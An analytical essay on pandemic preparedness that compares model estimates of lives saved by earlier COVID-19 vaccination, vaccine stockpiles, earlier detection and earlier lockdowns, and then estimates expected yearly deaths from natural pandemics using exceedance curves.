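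The study of Brazil shows how a wave affects the benefit of earlier vaccination. Vaccination there began on January 17, 2021, and the Gamma variant filled the hospitals from late January to late March. Ferreira and colleagues shifted the vaccination record four and eight weeks earlier, counting any doses that would have fallen before January 17 as given on that day. The first four weeks would have saved about 23,000 more people over 60, and the next four another 24,000. For people over 80, the second four weeks would have saved fewer lives than the first (4,700 against 6,400), while for people in their sixties they would have saved slightly more (10,800 against 9,800). Brazil vaccinated the oldest first, so a four-week shift already protected many of them before the worst of the wave, while people in their sixties were vaccinated later and needed the full eight weeks.

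A slightly modified version of the model behind the 19.8 million estimate, fitted to reported deaths, estimates the effect of starting vaccination 30, 60 and 90 days earlier in the United Kingdom and the United States. By July 1, 2021, starting 30 days earlier would have saved 10,000 people in the UK and 53,000 in the US, and starting 90 days earlier would have saved 48,000 and 130,000. In the UK, lives saved rise more than proportionally with an earlier start, because infections were already climbing steeply in the winter of 2020 and 30 days would have protected few people before the peak. In the US, they rise less than proportionally, because deaths were spread more evenly over time and there would not have been enough doses for a start 90 days earlier.

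The highest figures come from a model of the state of Rio de Janeiro. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* (Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2022) estimates that starting 30 days sooner would have prevented 31,657 deaths there. That scenario also makes vaccination 25% faster, so dividing by 30 would overstate the effect of starting a day sooner. With the same faster pace, starting only 10 days sooner prevents 15,129 deaths. The difference is about 16,500 deaths over 20 days, or roughly 825 a day, which is a better estimate of the effect of each day.

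| Place | Days gained | Lives saved per day | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without China | 232 | 36,000 | 5.7 |
| Brazil, people over 60 only | 56 | 840 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | first 30 | 330 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | next 60 | 630 | 9 |
| United States | first 30 | 1,770 | 5.3 |
| United States | next 60 | 1,280 | 3.9 |
| State of Rio de Janeiro | 11th to 30th | 830 | 48 |

The figures in the last column are divided by total population, and all except Rio de Janeiro's lie between about 4 and 10. The UK and US figures are weak support for the global one because they come from almost the same model. The Brazilian figure is better support because its method doesn't simulate transmission. But it covers the weeks around a very severe wave, when vaccinating a day earlier would have saved more lives than usual, while the global figure is an average over 232 days, many of them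 less severe.

The figure for Rio de Janeiro is probably much too high. Libotte and colleagues fitted their transmission rate to data from before vaccination began, using a formula with a term that grows exponentially over time. People in the model don't become more careful as deaths mount, so the epidemic keeps accelerating until vaccination catches up. In the model, 893 people in the state die on June 4, 2021 if vaccination started 30 days late, and 34 if it started 30 days early. Vaccinating people before a wave takes off does save far more lives than vaccinating them during it, as the model shows, but the model overstates how large such a wave would get.

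Estimates of how many lives earlier vaccines would have saved can depend as much on how researchers treat transmission as on the approval dates they assume. One US study used two methods. The first takes the COVID-19 deaths recorded each week and reduces them according to how many more people would have been vaccinated by then. The second simulates the spread of the virus, including people's tendency to take more care when deaths rise. For approval in August 2020, about four months early, the first method gives 130,000 lives saved and the second gives 350,000. For approval just four weeks early, they give 17,000 and 112,000. The first method's estimates are too low because it ignores the infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on. Approval in August 2020 would have required deliberately infecting volunteers to test the vaccines, and factories would have had to be ready by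 then.

Earlier vaccination only postpones some deaths. Someone vaccinated in September 2020 loses protection sooner than someone vaccinated in December, and may be vulnerable again when the next wave comes. In the UK and US model, starting 90 days earlier saves 130,000 American lives by July 2021, but only 65,000 by January 2022. In some runs, the earlier start results in more deaths by January 2022 than the actual dates do. The result depends heavily on how long protection lasts, which researchers still find hard to measure. The global study includes boosters, but it counts deaths only up to the end of 2021, just as Omicron was taking off. Some of the 8.33 million people it counts as saved might have died in 2022 instead.

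### A vaccine that exists before the outbreak

The 100 Days Mission still leaves more than three months without a vaccine. Researchers are trying to close that gap with vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, which governments could stockpile before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine*, modeled such a vaccine against sarbecoviruses, the group of coronaviruses that includes the causes of SARS and COVID-19. They assumed it prevents 75% of severe disease but only 35% of infections, and that countries start giving it to people over 60 once the world has reported 1,000 deaths, which happened with COVID-19 in February 2020.

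With enough doses for 60% of older people, the stockpile would have prevented 54% of COVID-19 deaths in the first year. Enough doses for 40% of them would have prevented 40% of deaths, and enough for 80% would have prevented 65%. Allowing for uncertainty, the results range from 21% to 78%. If each country had kept its own stockpile, covering between 20% of older people in the poorest countries and 80% in the richest, the stockpiles would have prevented 50% of deaths. In Italy, the 60% stockpile would have cut first-year deaths from 124,500 to 59,900.

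These results are for a vaccine that does not yet exist. When the study came out, most candidates were still in preclinical research, and nobody had tested whether they produce the right immune response in people. Two of the study's authors work for CEPI, which has an interest in such vaccines. A stockpile against sarbecoviruses would do nothing against a new influenza virus. As in the study of the 100-day goal, the researchers assumed that governments would have kept the same restrictions.

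The gains from a stockpile and from faster vaccine development overlap, so adding them would count some lives twice. Whittaker and colleagues simulated a future coronavirus pandemic in which a vaccine specific to that virus takes either 250 or 100 days. If it takes 250 days and a country imposes strict measures briefly, then mild ones, the stockpile cuts deaths from 7.6 to 3.6 per 1,000 people. It would also let the country spend 85 fewer days under restrictions without having more deaths than it would with no stockpile. If the specific vaccine takes only 100 days, the stockpile saves fewer lives and just 4 days of restrictions. The stockpile would help more in places that wait longer for the specific vaccine. During COVID-19, the typical African country vaccinated 1% of its people 135 days after the first country did, compared with 32 days in Europe.

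Without restrictions, the stockpile prevents more than half of the deaths, and a similar share whether the specific vaccine takes 250 days or 100. A virus that spreads as fast as early COVID-19 infects most people within a few months if nobody tries to slow it, so even a 100-day vaccine comes too late for many of those who die. The global study's figure of 8.33 million lives also depends on the restrictions that countries imposed in 2020, which kept most people uninfected long enough for a vaccine to help them.

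## What would earlier detection of an outbreak have saved?

Earlier detection of an outbreak would let vaccine developers start sooner. It would also let governments slow the spread while cases are still few, using non-pharmaceutical interventions such as school closures and limits on gatherings.

In two models of England, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented between half and three-quarters of deaths in the first wave of COVID-19. But the monitoring systems researchers have proposed might have detected the virus only about three days sooner. European governments and the United States took more than two months to act on the warning they had.

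### What a week is worth while cases are doubling

Early in an outbreak almost everyone can catch the virus, so the number of new cases multiplies by roughly the same factor every day. If that factor is r, the doubling time in days is

T = ln 2 / ln r

and N new cases a day become N × 2^(t/T) after t days. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that confirmed cases in England grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day until restrictions began to work in late March 2020. The doubling time was therefore 0.693 / 0.191, or 3.6 days.

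At that rate, 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, so a country with 10,000 new cases a day had about 2,600 a week earlier. If restrictions start at 2,600 cases and work as well as they would have at 10,000, the whole wave is about a quarter of the size. Starting another week earlier, at about 700 cases a day, divides the wave by 3.8 again. The second week prevents fewer cases than the first, because it lowers daily cases by fewer than 2,000, compared with 7,400 for the first.

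Acting a day earlier matters less in a slower outbreak. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* estimates that intervening four weeks earlier in Sierra Leone would have prevented about 8,800 deaths and halved the total loss of health. In England in March 2020, acting four days earlier would have halved the number of cases.

### Could anyone have noticed COVID-19 sooner?

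*Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) simulated three ways of watching for new viruses: testing hospital emergency patients with severe symptoms of infection, testing sewage at city treatment plants every day, and testing passengers with symptoms on incoming international flights. All three rely on laboratory tests rather than frontier AI. The tests look for genetic sequences shared by a family of viruses, so they can find a new virus only if it belongs to a known family, as the cause of COVID-19 did.

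Each simulation starts with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, and so on. The monitoring system has a fixed chance of catching each case. Once it has caught enough cases and the delay for illness and testing has passed, the simulation stops and counts everyone infected so far. Liu and colleagues ran it 100 times for each system, assuming the system was already in place in Wuhan and covered 650,000 people.

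Wuhan's health authorities received the first report of an outbreak of pneumonia on December 29, 2019. By then the virus had infected an estimated 3,413 people. By the study's estimates, hospital monitoring would have found the outbreak after 2,292 infections, about three days (0.43 weeks) earlier. Wastewater monitoring would have needed 4,575 infections, so it would have found the outbreak later than it was actually detected. Testing air passengers would not have helped either, because few people are ill and flying at the same time.

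The gain from hospital monitoring is small because new diseases were already usually discovered in hospitals. To match the actual date of detection, Liu and colleagues had to assume that ordinary care was two-thirds as likely to catch each case as systematic testing would have been. Systematic testing would therefore have found the virus after a third fewer infections. Because infections in their model multiply by 2.5 each week, that means detecting it only three days earlier.

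The poor result for wastewater depends partly on the size of Wuhan's treatment plants. Sewage tests detect a virus only once it has infected a certain share of the people a plant serves, so at a larger plant more people must be infected before the tests detect it. Wastewater monitoring would have detected the outbreak earlier than it was actually detected if each plant had served fewer than 480,000 people. The median plant worldwide serves far fewer, about 30,000.

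Liu and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the average number of infections by the time a system raises the alarm:

infections at detection ≈ d × R₀^g / p

Here d is the number of cases the system must catch, p is the chance of catching each one, R₀ is the number of people each case infects at first, and g is the delay, measured in generations of infection. Suppose it takes 10 hospital patients to raise an alarm, 3% of infected people go to hospital, each person infects 2.5 others, and the delay is two generations. The alarm would come after 10 × 2.5² / 0.03, or about 2,100 infections. Doubling the share of cases caught would halve that number, while cutting the delay by one generation would reduce it to about 830. So for a virus that spreads this fast, quicker results can help more than wider testing, although hospital monitoring will always be delayed by the time it takes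 people to become seriously ill.

The three-day figure is uncertain, and the true gain could plausibly be zero or more than a week. When Liu and colleagues tested their model on the first COVID-19 cases in the 50 US states, its predictions were off by an average of 0.97 weeks, more than twice the gain they found for Wuhan. The gain would also differ greatly for other diseases. In the model, hospital monitoring could have found HIV 110 weeks earlier, and wastewater monitoring could have found a polio outbreak when it was about half as large. Liu and colleagues conclude that such systems could substantially reduce the harm from some future pandemics but would not have changed the course of COVID-19.

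### How many deaths would earlier restrictions have prevented?

Arnold and colleagues divided England's first wave into three periods. Each day's cases were about 1.21 times the previous day's at first, 1.06 times once voluntary distancing took effect, and 0.96 times under lockdown. In their model, starting both distancing and lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 34,385 of the 46,393 deaths by June 1, 2020, or 74%. Starting both two weeks earlier would have prevented 43,318, or 93%. The doubling formula predicts the same reductions because the researchers assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to confirmed cases.

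Locking down a week earlier would also have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Cases fell by only about 4% a day under lockdown, so undoing one week of growth took about a month.

A more detailed model gives a smaller benefit. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives in England's first wave, reducing deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). They moved only the lockdown earlier, whereas Arnold and colleagues also moved the voluntary distancing that came before it. Knock and colleagues also modeled care homes separately. Infections there kept rising after the lockdown began, so fewer cases in the wider community might not have reduced care home deaths by the same proportion.

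In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020), Pei, Kandula and Shaman simulated what would have happened if the country had imposed the same measures one or two weeks earlier. The first version, posted in May 2020, concluded that acting a week earlier could have prevented 36,000 of the 65,300 deaths up to May 3, according to David Adam's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns*. Arnold and colleagues cite a slightly lower share from the same study, 54%, and 89% for acting two weeks earlier. In its review of the preprint, Johns Hopkins criticized the treatment of all restrictions as a single package and thought the results applied mainly to densely populated cities.

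The Chinese studies count cases, not deaths. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) used smartphone location data to simulate the spread among 340 cities. China's measures would have reduced cases by 66% if they had come one week earlier, 86% if two weeks and 95% if three. The virus would have reached 192, 130 or 61 cities, respectively, instead of 308. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins warn that the study's estimate of total cases may be far too low and that, because it assumes that people infect nobody after detection, it may overstate the benefit of isolating cases.

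Another Chinese model suggests similarly fast growth. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that Yang and colleagues estimated 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had come five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had come five days later. That 8.6-fold difference over ten days corresponds to a doubling time of 3.2 days.

In *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues (2026) estimated how many deaths earlier warning would prevent. They simulated a wave like that of the Omicron variant in Ontario's population of 14 million. Detecting it through wastewater one day earlier would prevent 81 deaths, and detecting it ten days earlier would prevent 702. For a wave like that of XBB, a later variant that spread more slowly, the corresponding figures are 8 and 79. At a cost of 15 million Canadian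 dollars a year, the monitoring program would be good value if it gave at least three days' warning of one Omicron-like wave a decade.

| Place and estimate | Days gained | Deaths prevented per day gained | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, Arnold and colleagues | first 7 | 4,900 | 88 |
| England, Arnold and colleagues | next 7 | 1,300 | 23 |
| England, Knock and colleagues | first 7 | 3,300 | 59 |
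| United States, Pei and colleagues | first 7 | 5,100 | 16 |
| Ontario, wave like Omicron | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| Ontario, wave like XBB | 10 | 8 | 0.6 |

Starting vaccination a day earlier in the UK would have saved between 5 and 9 people per million, so starting restrictions a day earlier in March 2020 would apparently have saved roughly ten times as many. Restrictions reduce everyone's contacts at once, while vaccination protects people gradually. But these studies of restrictions cover only the period up to the spring or summer of 2020, and some of the people counted as saved would have caught the virus later. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

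Ontario's figures are much lower partly because many people already had some immunity when Omicron arrived. The figures also apply to detecting a new wave of a familiar virus. Sahakyan and colleagues caution that wastewater monitoring may be of limited use early in an outbreak of a new virus, because scientists need time to develop a reliable test for it.

### Would governments have acted on the warning?

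The Ontario estimate assumes that each day of earlier warning brings restrictions a day earlier, and that the restrictions cut transmission by 75%. In early 2020, governments took much longer to respond.

| Event | Date | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| First report to Wuhan's health authorities | December 29, 2019 | 0 |
| Lockdown of Wuhan | January 23, 2020 | 25 |
| Lockdown of Italy, the first in Europe | March 9 | 71 |
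| National emergency in the United States | March 13 | 75 |
| Mandatory lockdown in England | March 24 | 86 |

*Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset* (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021) gives the date for Wuhan, and *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* gives the date for the United States. At the growth rate Liu and colleagues used, infections in Wuhan multiplied about 26-fold in the 25 days between the first report and the lockdown. If hospital monitoring had moved both the report and the lockdown three days earlier, Wuhan would have had a third fewer infections when the lockdown began. If the authorities had instead locked down a week after the actual report, it would have had about 90% fewer.

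Deciding that quickly would have been hard. To achieve the 95% reduction that Lai and colleagues estimate for acting three weeks earlier, the government would have had to close Wuhan on January 2, four days after the first report and nine days before scientists published the virus's genome.

England could have begun restrictions a week earlier without detecting the virus any sooner. The mandatory lockdown would then have started on March 17, 79 days after the first report and eight days after Italy's. The 34,000 deaths that Arnold and colleagues estimate therefore resulted mostly from slow decisions. A better warning system would have prevented them only if it had changed those decisions.

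Whether an earlier warning would have saved lives depends on what prompts a government to act. Suppose the virus escapes from Wuhan anyway, but the world learns of it three days sooner. A country that acts a fixed number of days after the first warning would lock down three days earlier. In England, that would have meant 44% fewer cases and perhaps 20,000 fewer deaths. But a country that acts when its own patients start dying would lock down at the same point in its epidemic, and the extra warning would save nobody. England was closer to the second kind. The government began its measures on March 12, a week after the country's first COVID-19 death, by asking people with a cough or fever to isolate themselves.

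Better detection inside each country might therefore have helped more than a slightly earlier warning from Wuhan. Defense One's *How the Coronavirus Became an American Catastrophe* (2020) says the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported only 15 positive tests on the last day of February 2020. It argues that earlier testing could have prevented the catastrophe. With more tests, the government would have had a better idea, two weeks before it declared an emergency, of how far the virus had spread. It might still have waited, as England did after its first deaths.

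*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports that Chinese cities that imposed several restrictions before their first confirmed case had 37% fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited. This comparison uses actual outbreaks, but the cities that acted early may have differed in other ways.

People can also respond to a warning without government orders. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that closing down two weeks earlier would have reduced Spain's deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic from the actual 23,467 to 3,487. If people had changed their behavior voluntarily just as early, with no closures, it estimates there would have been 11,430 deaths. An early warning that the public believes could therefore save many lives even if the government is slow to act.

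### Why the gains from detection and vaccines do not add up

Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days of the 100 Days Mission begin only once someone has detected and characterized a threat. In the scenario behind the figure of 8.33 million lives, they begin on January 11, 2020, 13 days after the first report in Wuhan. Earlier detection would have moved up that date, and the first vaccination with it, if scientists had also sequenced the virus and published its genome sooner.

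Earlier vaccines would have saved an estimated 25,000 to 36,000 lives for each day gained, so gaining three days would have saved another 75,000 to 108,000 people. Publishing the genome on the day of the first report would have gained 13 days and saved about 325,000 to 470,000. These figures are rough because they apply an average over 232 days to a few days at the start.

Earlier restrictions and a faster vaccine would prevent some of the same deaths, as would a stockpile and a faster vaccine, so their gains can't simply be added. For example, earlier restrictions alone might prevent 40% of deaths and a faster vaccine alone 50%. If the vaccine still prevented half of the deaths that remained after the restrictions, the two together would prevent 70% of deaths, rather than the 90% that adding them gives.

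Restrictions and vaccines can also strengthen each other, because restrictions keep people uninfected until a vaccine arrives. Suppose 100 people would die in an outbreak. Restrictions alone might postpone 60 of those deaths but prevent only 10, because the virus returns when restrictions end. A vaccine alone might prevent 20, because it comes after most people have caught the virus. With both, most of the 60 people might get vaccinated before the virus reaches them, so the combination could save 50 lives, more than the 30 from adding the separate effects.

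This is why Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate the combined effect of behavior changes and vaccination in the United States, which they find saved close to 800,000 lives between February 2020 and February 2024. The avertable share in the four-factor formula likewise has to come from a comparison in which detection, restrictions and vaccines all change together.

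## How many pandemic deaths should be expected in an average year?

Expected annual deaths are the first factor in the formula for lives lost to delay, and the examples so far have used a placeholder of 1 million. Estimates for natural pandemics range from about 240,000 to 2.5 million deaths a year. They differ mainly in the estimated frequency of pandemics at least as bad as COVID-19, which are too rare for that frequency to be measured directly.

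### From rare events to a yearly average

Suppose pandemics came in only three sizes.

| Deaths in the pandemic | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of one at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 12.5% |
| 5 million | 2% | 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 0.5% |

Each figure in the third column is the death toll multiplied by its probability, and they add up to 610,000 deaths a year. The largest 4% of pandemics cause 82% of these deaths.

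Insurers call the figures in the last column exceedance probabilities. Plotting them against the death toll gives an exceedance curve. Real pandemics can be any size, so researchers estimate the whole curve and calculate the area under it. If r(s) is the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than s people, then

expected annual deaths = ∫ r(s) ds

In the example, the curve is at 12.5% for the first 100,000 deaths, 2.5% from there to 5 million, and 0.5% from there to 100 million. The three rectangles have areas of 12,500, 122,500 and 475,000, which again total 610,000.

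The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability, so the largest pandemic in the example has a return period of 200 years. After a pandemic that large, the chance of another within the next 25 years is still about 12%.

### Estimates from past pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, considered only influenza, which has caused pandemics fairly regularly for 300 years. They separated pandemics that kill more than 0.1% of the world's people from milder ones. They estimated from history that the milder ones occur about twice a century. There is little historical data on severe ones besides the influenza of 1918, so they fitted a curve to results from a commercial model of the United States that insurers use, and scaled those results up to the world.

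| | Milder pandemics | Severe pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Average share of the world's people killed | 0.025% | 0.58% |
| Expected deaths per year | 37,000 | 680,000 |

The estimated total is about 720,000 pandemic deaths in an average year, with a range of 430,000 to 1 million. The average severe pandemic in this estimate would have killed 43 million people if it had struck in 2015.

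Marco Marani and his colleagues looked at every kind of epidemic instead. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each one's intensity, the number of deaths per 1,000 people in the world per year. To find out how common each intensity is, they used only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines or drugs might have ended later ones. A generalized Pareto distribution, a formula that statisticians use for rare extremes, fits these records well. It puts the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i at

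H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

The factor of 0.38 accounts for the 62% of epidemics that had, or probably had, an intensity below 0.001, which is about 8,000 deaths a year today.

This formula describes one epidemic, so the yearly risk also depends on how many epidemics occur each year, which has varied ninefold over the centuries. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the distribution of intensities fixed and used the frequency of epidemics from 2000 to 2019. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would be expected once every 400 years on average now, compared with once every 91 years at the time.

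Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used this work in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023) to judge how much governments should spend on vaccine factories. They took the slightly revised figures from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Only 7 of the latest 20 years had an epidemic large enough to be counted, so the yearly chance of exceeding intensity i is 7/20 of H(i). They estimate that pandemics will cost the world $712 billion a year, made up of $519 billion for lives lost, $112 billion for lost output and $81 billion for lost schooling.

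The paper doesn't give the number of deaths, but it can be calculated from the paper's method. The paper values a life at $1.3 million and assumes that this value rises by 1.6% a year as incomes grow. With a discount rate of 4%, that growth raises the annual figure by a factor of 0.04 / (0.04 − 0.016), or 1.67. Dividing the annual figure of $519 billion by 1.67 and then by $1.3 million gives about 240,000 deaths a year.

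That estimate may be too low even on its own assumptions. It uses probabilities described as the chance that a pandemic arrives in a given year, but includes only one year of deaths for each pandemic. If the probabilities do refer to the starting year, a three-year pandemic like that of 1918 would kill three times as many people as the estimate includes.

### An estimate from simulated pandemics

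The highest estimate, an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. They simulated the next year 100,000 times. In each simulation, new viruses may jump from animals to people and spread along travel routes, while governments respond with the medicines and public health measures they have. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the 2.5 million deaths and coronaviruses for 890,000. Viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola add only 26,000. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, published the first version of the study in 2023. The newer version, a chapter in the fourth edition of the reference work *Disease Control Priorities*, gives the same estimate of 2.5 million.

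Coronaviruses account for only about half of the difference from Fan and colleagues' estimate. The rest comes from influenza, for which the simulations give more than twice as many deaths. An earlier influenza model by Nita Madhav, who led the study, gave substantially fewer deaths than Fan and colleagues' 720,000. Such a large change between models from the same researcher suggests that the results depend heavily on how the model works. Outsiders can't examine the model in full because its code is proprietary. Six of the seven researchers work or have worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

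### How likely is another COVID-19?

Each team's work includes a yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19, or of one close to it in size.

| Estimate | Diseases covered | Chance per year of a pandemic like COVID-19 or worse | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | 1.6% (over 7 million deaths) | 720,000 |
| Marani and colleagues | All epidemic diseases | 1.7% | No figure |
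| Glennerster and colleagues | All epidemic diseases | 1% | 240,000, from their cost figures |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza, coronaviruses, hemorrhagic fevers | 2–3% | 2.5 million |

The estimates differ more than these percentages suggest, because the teams count COVID-19's deaths differently. Marani and colleagues used the deaths reported by mid-2021, about 2.5 million a year. They also estimated the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 would have been if nobody had tried to slow its spread. Assuming eight times as many deaths, they found a return period of 209 years, or a chance of 0.5% a year. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* confuses the two cases. It gives the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 as 2% a year and says that someone born in 2000 would have had a 38% chance of experiencing one by now. In Marani and colleagues' paper,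 38% is the chance of experiencing a pandemic with the eightfold death toll over a 100-year life.

The 1% annual probability from Glennerster and colleagues is also based on about 2.5 million deaths a year, although they list 21.3 million COVID-19 deaths over three years, or about 7.1 million a year. With the higher figure, their curve gives a return period of about 220 years, or an annual probability of about 0.5%.

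Madhav and colleagues say they compared their simulations with the 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths reported by the end of 2022. But their curve gives a 4.2% chance per year of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million. A 2–3% chance on that curve corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. This is close to COVID-19's toll if we count excess deaths, which Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate at 27 million by December 2023 in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. The annual chance of a pandemic with that many deaths is therefore about 2.5% based on the simulations, compared with about 0.5% based on the historical record since 1600.

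The estimates differ as widely for far worse pandemics. The simulations put the annual chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people at 0.6%, or one about every 170 years on average. Fan and colleagues' curve gives one such influenza pandemic every 875 years. The curve that Glennerster and colleagues use gives one about every 860 years if the deaths are spread over two years.

### Why the largest pandemics matter most

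In nine out of ten simulated years, no respiratory outbreak begins that kills more than about 1,400 people. About half of all outbreaks kill an average of 120 people each. The 1.4% of outbreaks that each kill more than 50 million people cause 68% of all deaths, and those that kill fewer than 8 million cause 3%.

The estimate is hard to check against experience because pandemics that kill more than 100 million people account for 45% of the expected deaths in the simulations, but have only a 0.6% chance of occurring each year. At that rate, there is a 55% chance that a century passes without one. Such a century would have far fewer pandemic deaths than the long-run average, even if the model were exactly right.

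How much the most extreme pandemics add to expected deaths depends on how quickly the exceedance curve falls. In the formula of Marani and colleagues, doubling the intensity of a large epidemic reduces the chance of exceeding that intensity by only 39%. An epidemic twice as intense kills twice as many people per year, so each doubling adds 2 × 0.61, or 1.22, times as much to expected deaths as the one before. The total would grow without limit if nothing capped the death toll. In Fan and colleagues' curve, doubling the severity reduces the chance of exceeding it by 60%, so each doubling adds only 0.8 times as much as the one before and the total is finite.

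For a curve like that of Marani and colleagues, someone therefore has to choose an upper limit. Glennerster and colleagues stop at an intensity of 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year, which the 1918 influenza would have reached if it killed 100 million people in three years. Today that would be about 140 million deaths a year. They also report how other limits would change the cost, which gives these numbers of deaths:

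| Upper limit on intensity | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Half of 17.8 per 1,000 | 160,000 |
| 17.8 per 1,000 | 240,000 |
| Twice 17.8 per 1,000 | 300,000 |
| No limit short of human extinction | 590,000 |

More than half of the last figure comes from pandemics more intense than any in the record. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended an early version of their curve to such pandemics and found that one killing most of humanity would occur more often than once every 12,000 years on average. If it killed 4 billion people, this alone would add more than 330,000 deaths to the yearly average. But nobody knows whether the curve holds so far beyond the data.

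The simulated average depends less on the most extreme pandemics. If no pandemic could kill more than 100 million people, the average would fall from 2.5 million deaths a year to about 2.0 million. Madhav and colleagues warn that their assumptions about behavior might not hold in the worst pandemics. Governments might take much stronger measures than those in the model, or society might collapse and many more people would die.

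### Is the risk rising?

Madhav and colleagues believe the risk of pandemics is rising. They cite studies finding that epidemics from animal viruses have become more frequent and severe, at an accelerating rate for some viruses. Farming, deforestation and a warming climate bring people into contact with more animals, and air travel spreads new infections before anyone notices them. Marani and colleagues estimate that if diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur every 127 years on average, instead of every 400.

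Glennerster and colleagues note that the rate of large epidemics over the latest 20 years was low by historical standards, and they credit antibiotics and better hospitals. More viruses may be infecting people even as medicine and public health stop more outbreaks before they grow. Better testing also finds small outbreaks that doctors would once have missed, so the recorded increase in outbreaks can overstate the real one.

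The outbreaks that matter most are too few to show a trend. Madhav and colleagues found that the average size of outbreaks from animal viruses grew as they added more recent decades to the data. They think this is probably both because outbreaks are getting worse and because a longer record includes more of the rare large ones. Doubling the rate at which epidemics arrive would raise Glennerster and colleagues' estimate from 240,000 to about 390,000 deaths a year, so even knowing the trend would not close the gap between their estimate and the simulations.

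### Do records from before modern medicine apply?

The intensities in Marani and colleagues' curve all come from epidemics before 1946, including plague, which antibiotics can now treat. Using the frequency of epidemics in recent decades partly corrects for this, because it leaves out epidemics that medicine now prevents. But this correction assumes that medicine has reduced large and small epidemics by the same proportion. If hospitals and vaccines limit the largest epidemics most, the curve overstates the danger.

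The 1918 influenza killed 20 to 50 million people, or 1.1% to 2.7% of humanity. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that the same virus would kill 21 to 33 million people today, or at most a little under 0.5% of the population. They also cite studies warning that another virus could be worse than the 1918 one.

The difference greatly affects any historical average. Fan and colleagues list the death rates of seven influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2000. Adding COVID-19, with 15 to 27 million excess deaths, and applying the rates to a population of 8 billion gives a rough check on the models.

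| Period | Average deaths per year at today's population |
|---|---|
| 1700 to 2025 | 400,000–840,000 |
| 1901 to 2025 | 860,000–2.0 million |
| 1901 to 2025, with the 1918 virus as deadly as it would be today | 340,000–560,000 |
| 1901 to 2025, without the 1918 pandemic | 160,000–280,000 |

Including or excluding a single pandemic changes the average since 1901 by a factor of five or more. The record also casts some doubt on the simulations. If a pandemic that would kill at least 10 million people in today's world has a 4.2% chance of occurring each year, there should have been about five since 1901. Only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 were that deadly relative to population. At that rate, two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in ten. Since 1700, the expected number is about 14 and the record still contains only two, but the world of 1700 had fewer people and no air travel.

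The formula for the cost of delay uses the deaths expected in an average year with today's defenses, including the ability to develop a new vaccine within a year. None of the estimates measures exactly this. The curve of Marani and colleagues leaves out epidemics that medicine ended, and much of Fan and colleagues' estimate comes from the insurers' model from before COVID-19. The simulations by Madhav and colleagues include some medical technology and public health measures but assume no further gains from new kinds of vaccine. All three estimates may therefore be somewhat too high for this purpose. However, Fan and colleagues cover only one disease, and Madhav and colleagues leave out unknown viruses and the deaths that continue after a disease becomes permanent, which tend to make their estimates too low.

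### The range for natural pandemics

The evidence supports a range of about 250,000 to 2.5 million expected deaths a year from natural pandemics, excluding accidental and deliberate releases. The lower end is right only if there is a limit on how deadly pandemics can be and they arrive as rarely as in recent decades. The upper end is right only if large pandemics are now several times as common as they have been since 1700, which is possible because travel and contact with animals have increased.

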